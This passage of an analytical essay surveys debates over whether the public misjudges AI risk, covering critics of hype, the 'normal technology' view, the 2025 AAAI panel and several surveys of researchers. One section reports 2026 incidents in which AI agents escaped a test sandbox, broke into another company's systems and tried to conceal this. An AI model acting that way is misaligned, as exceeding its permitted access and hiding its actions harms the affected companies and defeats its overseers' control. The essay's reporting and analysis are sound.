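A second group thought the public had been misled in the opposite direction, into being too impressed by AI. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper cited in the Future of Life Institute's letter, argued that large language models string together plausible text without understanding it and reproduce the prejudices in the text they learned from. Margaret Mitchell and her co-authors objected to the citation and published a joint statement against the letter. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said the letter took "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and set priorities that suited the institute's supporters. Musk's foundation was a major supporter. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said.

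Another co-author, the linguist Emily Bender, made the case against hype at length in *The AI Con* (2025), written with the sociologist Alex Hanna. Her later encyclopedia-style article, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), traces the problem to the name of the field. John McCarthy and his colleagues needed a label for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that would tie together varied research topics, appeal to a funder, and distance them from Wiener's cybernetics. Bender calls the label they chose a marketing term. When scientists talk earnestly about thinking machines, she argues, they benefit from everything their listeners have absorbed from science fiction. IBM and the AAAI panel had treated science fiction as a nuisance that made people afraid, but in Bender's account it helps people sell AI by making the machines seem more capable than they are.

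She also objects to using one word for a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, one that plays chess and one that writes text. Bender says these are separate systems, "all purpose-built". People who think a single thing does all of these jobs will naturally think it can learn to do anything.

She is right about the protein and chess programs, but her description doesn't fit a chatbot. She lists machine translation and large language models as different technologies, although by 2023 one chatbot could translate between dozens of languages, write computer programs and answer questions about both. Someone who had used one for an afternoon could conclude, without being misled by marketing, that a single system did many jobs.

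The critics have a stronger case when they say that researchers exaggerate. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, blames some of the hype on researchers who have credited AI systems with general reasoning or even sentience. Sometimes this is deliberate deception, but bad testing can also lead to exaggerated claims. If a program learned from text that included the exam questions, it may score well by remembering the answers, and the researcher may honestly report that it can reason. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) goes further and argues that the field should give up AGI as its overall aim, partly because there is no agreement on what intelligence or generality means.

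Another argument concerns AI companies' motives. A company that warns that its product might end the world is also telling investors how powerful the product is. And politicians who spend a hearing on extinction have less time to ask whether the company's current products discriminate against job applicants. The company benefits in both cases, even if nobody planned it.

Two AI researchers, Vincent Conitzer and Russell, raised a problem with this argument in a chapter of a 2025 AAAI report. They wondered whether companies "really benefit from a narrative that their technology will end humanity", since most industries don't advertise this way. In the 1950s IBM thought its sales depended on a calm public, while the critics of 2023 thought AI companies gained from a frightened one. Both could be true, because the companies of 2023 were selling to investors as much as to worried customers. But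 if a company can profit from either message, we can't judge from its profits which message is false and have to examine the hazard itself.

The critics of hype accept only part of the misperception claim. They think the public is wrong about what AI can do now and what it is likely to do later, and many of them regard superintelligence as a fantasy. But they don't think AI is safe, and they want people to worry about programs like the hospital's, which overlooks sick patients. They disagree with Hinton about which risk is real, and they want governments to restrain the companies, which public education would not do.

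### A few powerful voices

A related complaint is that the people issuing warnings do not speak for their profession. O'Donovan and colleagues wrote that "a few powerful voices" dominated the public debate and that most AI researchers had more ordinary concerns. In a survey in the summer of 2024, they asked researchers to name their single biggest worry about AI. About 3% named existential risk, about 5% named the public's misunderstanding of AI, and another 5% named hype.

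This is good evidence that extinction was not at the front of most researchers' minds, but much weaker evidence that they thought the warnings were wrong. Each person could name only one greatest worry, and even the most common answer, malicious use, got only about 11%. Only 7% named jobs, but that doesn't show that the other 93% were relaxed about unemployment. Another 4% named keeping AI aligned with human values or under human control. The study counted this separately from existential risk, even though people who fear extinction from AI usually expect it to happen through a failure of control.

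### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

If talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as Mitchell's complaint implies, those who have just read about it should care less about bias, misinformation and jobs. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published a test of this in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2025.

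The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online experiments that Hoes and Gilardi ran with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, and others about AI's possible benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then compared how worried the groups were about each kind of risk.

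The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. People in every group were much more concerned about problems such as biased decisions and job losses than about the end of humanity. Gilardi concluded that the public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

The experiments are the best evidence on this question, and they count against both the simplest version of the distraction argument and the old picture of a public obsessed with killer robots. They do support one part of the misperception claim, that alarming coverage makes people more alarmed. No experiment with headlines could settle whether the alarm is justified.

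However, reading a few headlines in a survey is much weaker exposure than three years of news, and the experiment can miss a small effect. If two groups of 1,000 people each answer a yes-or-no question, a difference of three percentage points could easily be due to chance. A larger problem is that the critics were mostly worried about the attention of institutions, not survey respondents. A reader can worry about both extinction and discrimination, but a parliamentary committee has a limited number of meetings and a foundation has a limited budget. Finding out whether extinction had crowded out other subjects there would require counting the meetings and grants devoted to each.

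### AI as normal technology

The third group accepted that AI would change the world but denied that it would do so quickly or get out of hand. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) set out this position in April 2025. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had already written a book about AI products that don't work as advertised. They counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they did not mean the word as an insult. They rejected treating AI as a separate species, a habit they saw in optimists and pessimists alike.

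Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's large economic effects to take decades, which would give people time to notice and correct problems. Their main argument distinguishes between inventing a method, building a product with it, and getting people to adopt the product and reorganise their work around it. Each step takes time, and a breakthrough in methods does little to speed up adoption. Factories, hospitals and courts change slowly for reasons unrelated to how capable the software is.

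Medicine is a good example, and the same researchers later used it themselves. If a drug takes four years to discover and eight years to test on patients (round numbers, for illustration), an AI that did the discovery overnight would cut the total from twelve years to eight. That is a big improvement, but the whole process would be only 1.5 times as fast, however intelligent the AI is. To speed it up further, someone would have to find a better way of testing drugs and persuade a regulator to accept it.

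Slow adoption is the strongest argument against expecting a sudden transformation, and it holds even if AI is impressive. But the argument applies much better to benefits than to harms, because slow adoption protects people only from uses of AI that need someone's permission. A hospital has to approve a new system, train its staff and worry about lawsuits, while a criminal who uses AI to break into the hospital's computers does none of these things.

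Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that they were describing what they saw as the median outcome, and attached no probabilities to the alternatives. But the median gives little information about the size of a hazard. Someone who gave normal technology a 90% chance and disaster a 10% chance would have the same median outcome, and would have good reason to be frightened.

Their partial answer was that drastic precautions against superintelligence would "make things much worse" if AI turned out to be normal. For instance, a government that allowed only a handful of companies to build advanced AI might create a monopoly that lasted for decades, to guard against a rogue machine that never appeared. They preferred policies that would help in many possible futures. They called this resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb a shock from AI whatever its source. A hospital that can run on paper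 records for a week is better off whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign army or a program that nobody controls.

By November 2026 the position had shifted a little. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation to study how society adapts to AI. They wrote that they expected capabilities "to continue improving quickly" and took seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, the process Good had called an intelligence explosion. The 2025 essay had rejected a fast takeoff and saw no need to look further ahead than a world of advanced but controllable AI. The three now wanted to measure progress towards self-improving AI so that there would be some warning if it came.

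They still doubted that it was close. They wrote that AI had made rapid progress on tasks whose answers are easy to check, but much less on open-ended ones. When they had the best available AI agents carry out research projects and write them up, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. They planned to repeat the test regularly with newer models.

They also complained that AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics make the same mistake. Both assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine would overcome every obstacle, so they focus on the machine and neglect the obstacles. But the three also criticized people who wanted to keep existing institutions exactly as they were. They called resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and saw making AI systems behave as intended as one part of a broader set of defences.

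This group is the hardest of the three to place. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor told readers that a widespread fear rested on a mistaken picture of AI, and that keeping control would need no technical breakthrough. To that extent, they treated the fear of losing control as a misperception. But they blamed a theory held by experts more than public ignorance, gave detailed reasons for rejecting it, and recommended practical defences against accidents and misuse. By November 2026 they were mainly disputing how quickly the risk would develop and how best to respond to it.

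Their opponents sometimes explained the disagreement by psychology. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) argued that the 2025 essay was popular mainly because people, the writer included, would like it to be true. In *The left is missing out on AI*, Kagan-Kans (2026) similarly complained of the critics of hype that the political left had convinced itself to hate, mock and ignore AI at the same time. Both explanations may be partly right, but they repeat the misperception claim with the sceptics, rather than the public, as the confused party, and they don't address the argument about factories and hospitals.

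### The AAAI report of 2025

In 2025, AAAI published the findings of its second presidential panel on the future of AI, following the first in 2009. AAAI (2025) covered 17 subjects, from reasoning to geopolitics. Francesca Rossi of IBM, the association's president, chose 24 experienced researchers to work on it. At least four of them, Horvitz, Selman, Thomas Dietterich and Peter Stone, had been on the 2009 panel. Etzioni and Russell, who had argued over Etzioni's poll in 2016, both worked on the report.

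The association also surveyed its community and got 475 replies. Two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly in universities, about a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. Respondents could choose which subjects to answer questions about.

The chapter closest to the old concern about public misunderstanding was *AI Perception vs. Reality*, chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Its opening question was how researchers should challenge exaggerated claims about what AI can do. It describes 70 years in which hype was followed by disappointment and sometimes by an AI winter. It argues that perhaps most people in the world are encountering AI for the first time in the current boom, and that they "do not have the tools" to judge what they hear.

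That is a kind of deficit model, since it starts from something the public lacks, but the supposed misunderstanding has changed. The 2009 panel was concerned that people were too afraid of what AI might become, while Brooks was concerned that they were too impressed by what it could already do. He gave the example of truck drivers, who feared for their jobs because forecasters had said that self-driving trucks would soon replace them. Social scientists started working out what else the drivers could do for a living. The trucks didn't arrive on schedule, and the drivers had been misinformed by people who were too optimistic about AI.

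The chapter also cites a 2017 study by Horvitz and Ethan Fast of 30 years of press coverage. They found that the coverage had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic about AI, although worries about loss of control had been growing. If so, the press was an unlikely cause of public fear during most of the years when researchers were blaming it.

Of the 475 respondents, 36% chose to answer the questions on perception, which is about 171 people. They answered as follows.

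| Statement or proposal | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| The current perception of AI's capabilities matches reality | 79% disagreed |
| The mismatch is hindering AI research | 90% |
| The community should teach the public, press and investors about the variety of AI techniques | 87% |
| It should fact-check claims about AI | 78% |
| It should hold public debates and publish the recordings | 74% |
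| It should rate the maturity of AI technology every year | 61% |
| It should keep a record of predictions and check them | 59% |

The 79% amounts to about 135 people, or 28% of everyone who took the survey. The chapter acknowledges that people who chose this subject probably cared about it more than the others did. The question also did not specify whose perception it meant, and someone who thought the public was *underestimating* AI would also have said that perception did not match reality. The 90% comes from a question about how the mismatch was hindering research, which largely assumes that it was. Most of those who answered (74% of the total) said that hype was driving the direction of research, which is a complaint about funding and fashion among researchers.

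The respondents' favourite remedy was education, as it had been for the 2009 panel. They liked it noticeably more than a public record of predictions. The chapter reports that 40% agreed with keeping such a record and 29% strongly agreed, which makes 69%, but this figure is uncertain. A record from 2009 would have been useful because it would have tested the experts as well as the public.

The proposed education was about the diversity of AI techniques and had no message about risk. Many AAAI members work on methods other than the large language models that attract most of the money, so they had an understandable interest in investors hearing about other techniques. AAAI followed up with an online public discussion in June 2025, which UMBC advertised as offering practical ways to assess claims about AI. The following January, AIhub's *AAAI presidential panel* (2026) presented a video discussion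 of the same chapter.

The chapter on ethics and safety differed sharply from Brooks's, though both came from the same organisation. Conitzer and Russell, who chaired the ethics and safety chapter, wrote that rapid progress had made the risks more urgent and that "we currently lack technical and regulatory mechanisms to address them". They restated Wiener's argument about badly stated purposes and thought instrumental convergence made the problem worse.

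Conitzer and Russell also explained why the field had been slow to discuss this. After several AI winters, researchers had learned to avoid speculating about the future, and philosophers such as Bostrom did it instead. Conitzer and Russell thought this caution was out of date. Five years earlier, they wrote, most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading AI system by telling it in English to answer as a wise and peaceful person would. By 2025 companies were doing something very like that, though the methods were brittle. Their list of open questions for researchers included how to recognise the early signs of a system escaping human control, a question missing from the 2009 report.

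The respondents who chose this subject were mostly worried about more familiar problems, led by misinformation (75%) and privacy (59%). To make AI safer, 74% favoured education, 72% technical research and 61% regulation, so most of those who favoured education also favoured research. 56% wanted better coordination between researchers who study present harms and those who study future ones. O'Donovan and colleagues also report that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, and that 77% would put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

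The 2009 panel had advised researchers to tell the public that loss of control was unlikely, whereas the 2025 panel advised them to correct exaggerated claims about AI's abilities and treated loss of control as an unsolved research problem.

### The replies to the companies in September 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software, and reached the open internet. A swarm of about 700 AI agents then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and tried to hide what they had done, according to ABC11's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026). Anthropic and Meta also disclosed intrusions by their own models, which had been given internet access or had gained it by accident. The following month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI said AI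 could go "very badly", and Musk brought up his 2014 remark about nuclear weapons.

Some academics thought these warnings were misleading. UW News' *Q&A* (2026), a set of interviews with five University of Washington researchers, reported in its introduction that many AI experts considered "Terminator-esque claims" a distraction from the real risks of current systems. But none of the five told people not to worry. Franziska Roesner, a computer security researcher, found the break-ins "somewhat alarming" because companies were building complicated connected systems without standard safeguards or audits. She objected to the way people sensationalised the results "as AI risk". Ryan Calo, a law professor, asked whether OpenAI was trying to show that its systems were as scary as Anthropic's, but said the behaviour was concerning anyway.

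Roesner was right that the incidents involved ordinary security failures and that ordinary precautions would have helped. ABC reported that the companies had deliberately removed safeguards to test their systems' limits. But this doesn't separate the incidents from AI risk as clearly as she suggested. A conventional program in a badly built sandbox stays there unless somebody attacks the sandbox. OpenAI's agents found their own way out while trying to finish a test, and then concealed what they had done. The incidents required both the poor sandbox and the agents' behaviour, and a security engineer in 2015 would have been familiar with only the first.

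Noah Smith, a computer scientist at the same university, made a more careful objection. "We've been told that the beast got out of the cage," he said, but nobody outside the companies knew enough about the cage. How much the incidents implied about other systems depended on the tools, permissions and safeguards the agents had been given. The companies could have met this request for evidence by publishing more. Chirag Shah, who studies information systems, partly agreed that the laboratories were creating a scare to distract people from existing harms. He also agreed with Hinton about the security threats, and saw no contradiction between the two views.

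Sauvik Das, who works on AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the clearest academic version of the misperception claim that month. He told ABC that the "level of media hype that existential risk gets is disproportionate to its likelihood". Unlike many who had made the claim before him, he gave a reason. Better models need more chips and more good data, both were scarce, and he saw no plausible way for a model to get around the shortage and improve itself beyond human control. This is a serious point about how fast a model could improve, but the shortage would not stop an existing model from doing damage, and Das himself thought there was a real risk of AI helping someone make a biological weapon. Krystal Jackson, of the Institute for Security and Technology, told the same reporter that "people's intuition that we're doing something dangerous is right".

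President Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes him as saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He allowed that the government could put up guardrails, but thought that "a lot of negative forces" were raising the subject when they shouldn't be. The people raising it included the heads of the AI companies he wanted to see win. His main argument was about competition and didn't depend on whether he thought the danger was real. Only the remark about negative forces resembles the misperception claim, because it attributes concern about AI to the people who bring it up.

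## What researchers believed about the risk and about the public

Many people who told the public that AI experts weren't worried were guessing what their colleagues thought. Oren Etzioni had a poll in 2016, but its questions were only about dates. Several teams have since asked AI researchers how likely they think a catastrophe is, what worries them most and, in two cases, what they make of other people's fears. The answers show that many researchers did believe the public misunderstood AI, but they give much less support to the idea that the field saw nothing to worry about.

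### The probability of an extremely bad outcome

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led the longest-running series of these surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds and compares them with one from 2016. In 2022 the researchers invited people who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences the year before. In 2023 they added three more conferences and a journal.

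For the main question, respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist one day. The term meant unaided machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then assigned probabilities totaling 100% to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (with human extinction as the example).

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
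|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

A median of 5% means at least half of the respondents answered 5% or more, and at least half answered 5% or less. The average is less stable because a few very high answers can raise it. It fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share who gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. ChatGPT, the open letter asking for a pause and the statement on extinction all appeared between those two surveys, so researchers were evidently not just repeating the news.

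In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. A newspaper could truthfully have reported both that most AI researchers expected advanced AI to turn out well and that most of them (58%) saw at least a 5% chance of something like human extinction.

Someone who thinks such machines are impossible has to answer this question as if they were possible. But Grace and her colleagues also asked about extinction directly. They asked each respondent one of three questions, chosen at random. The first was about the probability that advances in AI would one day wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. The second was about the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause this. The third repeated the first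 with a limit of 100 years. Of the respondents to each question, 47%, 51% and 41% respectively gave a probability of at least 10%.

Losing control is only one of the ways AI could wipe out humanity, so answers to the second question should be no higher than answers to the first. The gap may be due to chance, since different people answered each question, but these figures are not careful calculations.

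The question about safety research is easier to answer than a forecast because it asks for an opinion about priorities. Most of the increase came between 2016 and the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The survey defined safety research broadly, as work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks rather than making AI more capable. That covers the hospital program that overlooks sick patients as well as loss of control, so the 70% were not all asking for research on rogue machines. But they did think AI had problems beyond its image. Even in 2016, about half of the researchers who answered wanted more safety research, a year after *Popular Science* told its readers that the urgent challenge was branding, not technology. An earlier survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), also found that a strong majority favored giving such research priority. About 20% of the 2,652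 machine learning researchers contacted for that survey in 2019 took part.

Grace and her colleagues also summarised Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI will do precisely what people request even when the result is not what they wanted. Wiener had argued essentially the same thing in 1960. In 2023, 54% of respondents called this problem very important or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Andrew Ng's doubt that anyone could usefully work on the problem yet was thus closer to the field's opinion than his comparison with overpopulation on Mars.

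### Objections to the extinction questions

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the 2023 round because asking people for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity. The magazine linked the survey to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI as an existential risk. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on existential risks, funded the survey. O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran a rival survey at University College London (UCL), complained that the questions treated AI researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and hid how uncertain and divided those researchers were.

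In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replied that misunderstandings about the survey had led people to underestimate how robust it was. According to the journal article, the team paid people to take part and kept clues about the subject out of the invitations, so that people worried about extinction would have no special reason to accept. Most of the groups the team could compare responded at similar rates. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of AI smarter than people, which would be unlikely if many of them were campaigners.

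That is a fairly good answer to the suspicion that the wrong people replied, although with a response rate of 15% nobody can know what the rest think. It is a weaker answer to the objection about wording. Respondents who gave the year by which they expected high-level machine intelligence to have a 50% chance of being feasible put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for particular years gave answers that implied 34 years. The combined forecast for a 50% chance was 2047 when the question was about machines doing every *task* and 2116 when it was about every *occupation*, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

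Wording can matter even more when the risk is small. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes an earlier experiment on existential risk. People asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. Those asked for it as "1 in X", with examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, gave a median of about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The participants were members of the public, not AI researchers. Grace and colleagues mention the experiment and concede that a similar effect might apply to their own respondents, though they hope that training in mathematics reduces it.

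Other surveys got lower figures. In the 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, the median for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In a 2022 forecasting project, AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. The project's question had a deadline and did not count disempowerment, so the answers should be lower than those to Grace's question, but probably not this much lower.

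It would therefore be a mistake to calculate expected deaths by multiplying 5% by the world's population. The figure is better evidence that AI researchers had not ruled out the danger. Even if the wording encouraged people to write 5% when they would otherwise have written 1%, researchers who put the chance of extinction at 1% have not dismissed it.

### What researchers thought of other people's fears

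Grace and her colleagues asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were "due to misunderstandings of AI research". This question bears directly on the misperception claim, but it got much less attention than their questions on extinction. In 2023, 671 people answered it.

| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost entirely | 11% | 11% |
| To a large extent | 48% | 44% |
| Somewhat | 25% | 29% |
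| Not much | 14% | 15% |
| Hardly at all | 3% | 2% |

In the survey, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 70% wanted more safety research. Of a random group asked about misunderstanding, 55% said it largely or almost entirely explained people's concerns. If that group was typical, about one respondent in eight, at minimum, held this view while also giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

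A person can consistently believe that the public fears robots because of films and that a system with a badly chosen goal could still be a disaster. But AI researchers have rarely expressed both views in public, and have usually offered the misunderstanding as a reason to be calm.

The question also did not specify whose concerns it meant, so respondents might have been thinking of filmgoers, newspaper columnists or Geoffrey Hinton. The 11% who answered "almost entirely" held something close to the misperception claim. Those who answered "to a large extent" may also have believed there was a real hazard.

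In 2022 Julian Michael and others surveyed people who had published at conferences on computational linguistics, the study of language by computer. They got answers from 327 of a target population of 6,323, or about 5%. One question asked whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of those who replied, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed, but a researcher who put the chance at 2% could reasonably have disagreed that it was plausible.

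Respondents also predicted how their colleagues would answer some of the survey's questions. They greatly overestimated how many colleagues believed that scaling up existing methods alone would solve practical problems, presumably because those who believed it were more vocal. This result concerns research methods rather than danger, but it is a reason to distrust any researcher, worried or not, who says what "most people in the field" think without having asked them.

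### The UCL survey

O'Donovan and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers, which covered their view of the public in more detail. The team collected 43,325 AI papers posted online between 2020 and early 2024 and emailed 99,516 of their authors, chosen at random. The survey was open for a month in the summer of 2024, and respondents were not paid. About 7.6% of those invited started it. After removing unfinished surveys and people who had not given consent, the team had 4,260 responses, about 4% of those contacted. About 77% of these respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and 81% were men.

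Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that 54% of researchers thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

*Visions, values, voices* (2025), the project's first report, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, concluded that researchers tend to have a "deficit model" of the public. Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, cited this in Communications of the ACM as a sign of a mismatch between experts and the public. The report also found that researchers wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream", after the technology exists rather than while they are deciding what to build. In the dispute over GM food, people had asked for a say in what the technology was for, which is an upstream question.

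In the survey, company researchers agreed more often than university researchers that the public is too worried about AI's risks. Researchers in companies, universities and the public sector were about equally likely to agree with a separate statement, that most people do not understand the potential risks.

The second statement applies to a person who is terrified of *The Terminator*, but also to one who has never heard of deepfakes and worries too little. Wiener thought the public misunderstood machines in the latter way. Agreeing with the statement therefore doesn't show that a researcher wants the public to calm down. The first statement is much closer to the misperception claim, and it is the one on which researchers at companies and universities differed.

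Company researchers have an obvious business interest in a relaxed public, but they may also have seen more of what their products can and can't do, or have chosen to work for a company because they were less worried to begin with. They weren't simply promoting AI, since 7% of them named hype as their greatest worry, compared with 4% of university researchers.

Peter Kyle, then the British minister responsible for technology, expressed a similar view of the public. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) quotes him as saying that in the past "a fearful public have failed to fully grasp the potential for innovation". He wanted to avoid a repeat by inspiring confidence.

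### How researchers and the public compared

The UCL team borrowed some of its questions from surveys of the British public to check whether researchers and the public really disagreed. It used a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics, Britain's official statistics agency, for the main comparisons.

| | AI researchers, 2024 | UK public, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh or equal the risks | 87% | 57% |
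| Risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
| Do not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% |
| Most commonly chosen harms | Disinformation, use of data without consent, cybercrime | The same three |

Researchers and the public disagreed more about AI's benefits than about its harms. When researchers chose from a list of possible harms, 77% picked misinformation, 65% the use of personal data without consent and 59% cybercrime. Those were also the public's top three. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was people spending less time with one another.

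People who had never programmed picked the same main harms from the list as people with doctorates in AI, which counts against the view that the public has the risks wrong. The two groups differed much more over whether AI would benefit them, and explaining how it works may not change that. A call-centre worker might understand that AI could make her employer more efficient and still see no benefit for herself.

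The comparison is rough because the researchers worked in 92 countries, though the team found no substantial differences between those in Britain and the rest. Everyone also chose from the same list, which makes agreement easier, since an expert and a layman who both tick "cybercrime" may have different things in mind.

American polls show a similar pattern, however. In a 2023 survey by Grace's team, 86% of researchers said the spread of false information through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years. About 80% of registered voters polled that year were worried about it. Voters in that poll who had tried AI were generally less concerned than those who hadn't. The researchers had used AI far more than any of the voters, but they were about as concerned as the voters who had never tried it.

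A third survey, which the UCL paper summarises, grouped 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. The largest group of scientists, 41%, saw high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Only 21% of scientists and 4% of the public were simply positive. If knowing more about AI made people see less risk in it, few scientists should be in the first group.

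The British public is still worried about AI. *Mass unemployment, civil unrest* (Desmarais, 2026) reports on a King's College London survey of more than 4,500 people, most of whom expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. The researchers concluded that the public was watching AI "with more fear than excitement".

### Why a greatest worry is not a probability

The UCL survey's best-known result is that 3.4% of respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry. Karanam, who read and sorted thousands of the answers, called this "a clear corrective to the media hype" in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. Grace's surveys had found that around half of researchers gave extinction or something similar at least a 10% chance. These results may seem to contradict each other.

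An invented example shows how both can be right. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, and each gives extinction a 5% chance and a damaging flood of fake news a 95% chance. If a survey asks for their greatest worry, all 100 may well say fake news, and existential risk gets 0%. If it asks for a probability of extinction, the average is 5%. In a second field, three researchers give extinction a 90% chance and the other 97 give it none. Now 3% name it as their greatest worry, but the average probability is only

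0.03 × 90% = 2.7%.

The second field looks more frightened if we compare greatest worries, but the first does if we compare the average probability. People can take a risk seriously without it being their greatest worry. Most homeowners would probably name the mortgage or the damp before fire as their greatest worry about their house, and they still buy fire insurance.

Grace's 2023 survey contains both kinds of answer. Misinformation came first among 11 scenarios ranked by how much concern they deserved. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh, behind biased hiring and dangerous groups making weapons. This ranking is quite close to the UCL result, even though critics accused Grace's survey of exaggerating the risk of an apocalypse.

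The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. The team had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these add up to 12%, but the true share worried about losing control of AI is lower, because some answers counted in more than one category and others had nothing to do with losing control. The team also grouped malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use, and reported that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of them. On either count, researchers worried more about people using AI badly than about losing control of it. But because the 25% combines several categories, it is fairer to compare it with 12% at most than with 3%, and Karanam herself notes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story".

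Of the 3,718 people who answered, about 200 (5.4%) named public misunderstanding as a worry. The team printed one example, from a researcher who complained that people fail to recognise that "current AI is not intelligent". This researcher thought the public was too impressed by AI, which is a different complaint from IBM's. In an answer about hype, one respondent made both complaints, saying that people either overhype AI or see it as evil "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". Only 1.4% said that nothing worried them.

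Researchers' worries varied with whether they thought AGI was inevitable. About 5% of those who did named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't, while 2% of the first group and 10% of the second named hype. Some researchers evidently didn't worry about superintelligence because they didn't expect it, so their lack of worry is only as well founded as that forecast.

### How much the experts had thought about it

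A 2025 survey asked 111 AI experts about the main ideas of AI safety. Of the respondents, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. According to the survey's abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, fewer than the 37% one would expect given that it counts 63% as unfamiliar with the idea. The least worried respondents also tended to know the least about AI safety concepts.

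The survey's suggested remedy was to teach the concepts clearly. This is the deficit model again, applied to AI researchers instead of the public, and it deserves the same suspicion. People who find a subject silly don't read about it, so a lack of concern may have caused the lack of knowledge. A researcher can also understand that a machine can't finish its task once someone has switched it off, yet not know the term for this. Grace and her colleagues similarly found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, and there too causation could run in either direction.

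Researchers who had considered the subject did not all agree. In interviews with 25 leading researchers in 2025, 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Those at the leading companies took the possibility of a resulting intelligence explosion more seriously than those at universities. The interviewers had chosen people who worked at such companies or had published on self-improving AI, and had sought a variety of views, so the result cannot be generalized to the whole field.

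Expertise has not made researchers good at forecasting even the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a panel's predictions of how well AI would do on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best system to solve 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% of one recent set. The problems change over time, so later sets may be harder, but the experts seem to have predicted this result about five years too late.

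### How fast researchers wanted AI to go

In 2023, researchers were divided over the pace of AI development. Grace's team asked them which speed over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, and 35% chose slower than the current speed, 27% the current speed and 39% faster. In the UCL survey a year later, about 40% disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and 29% agreed.

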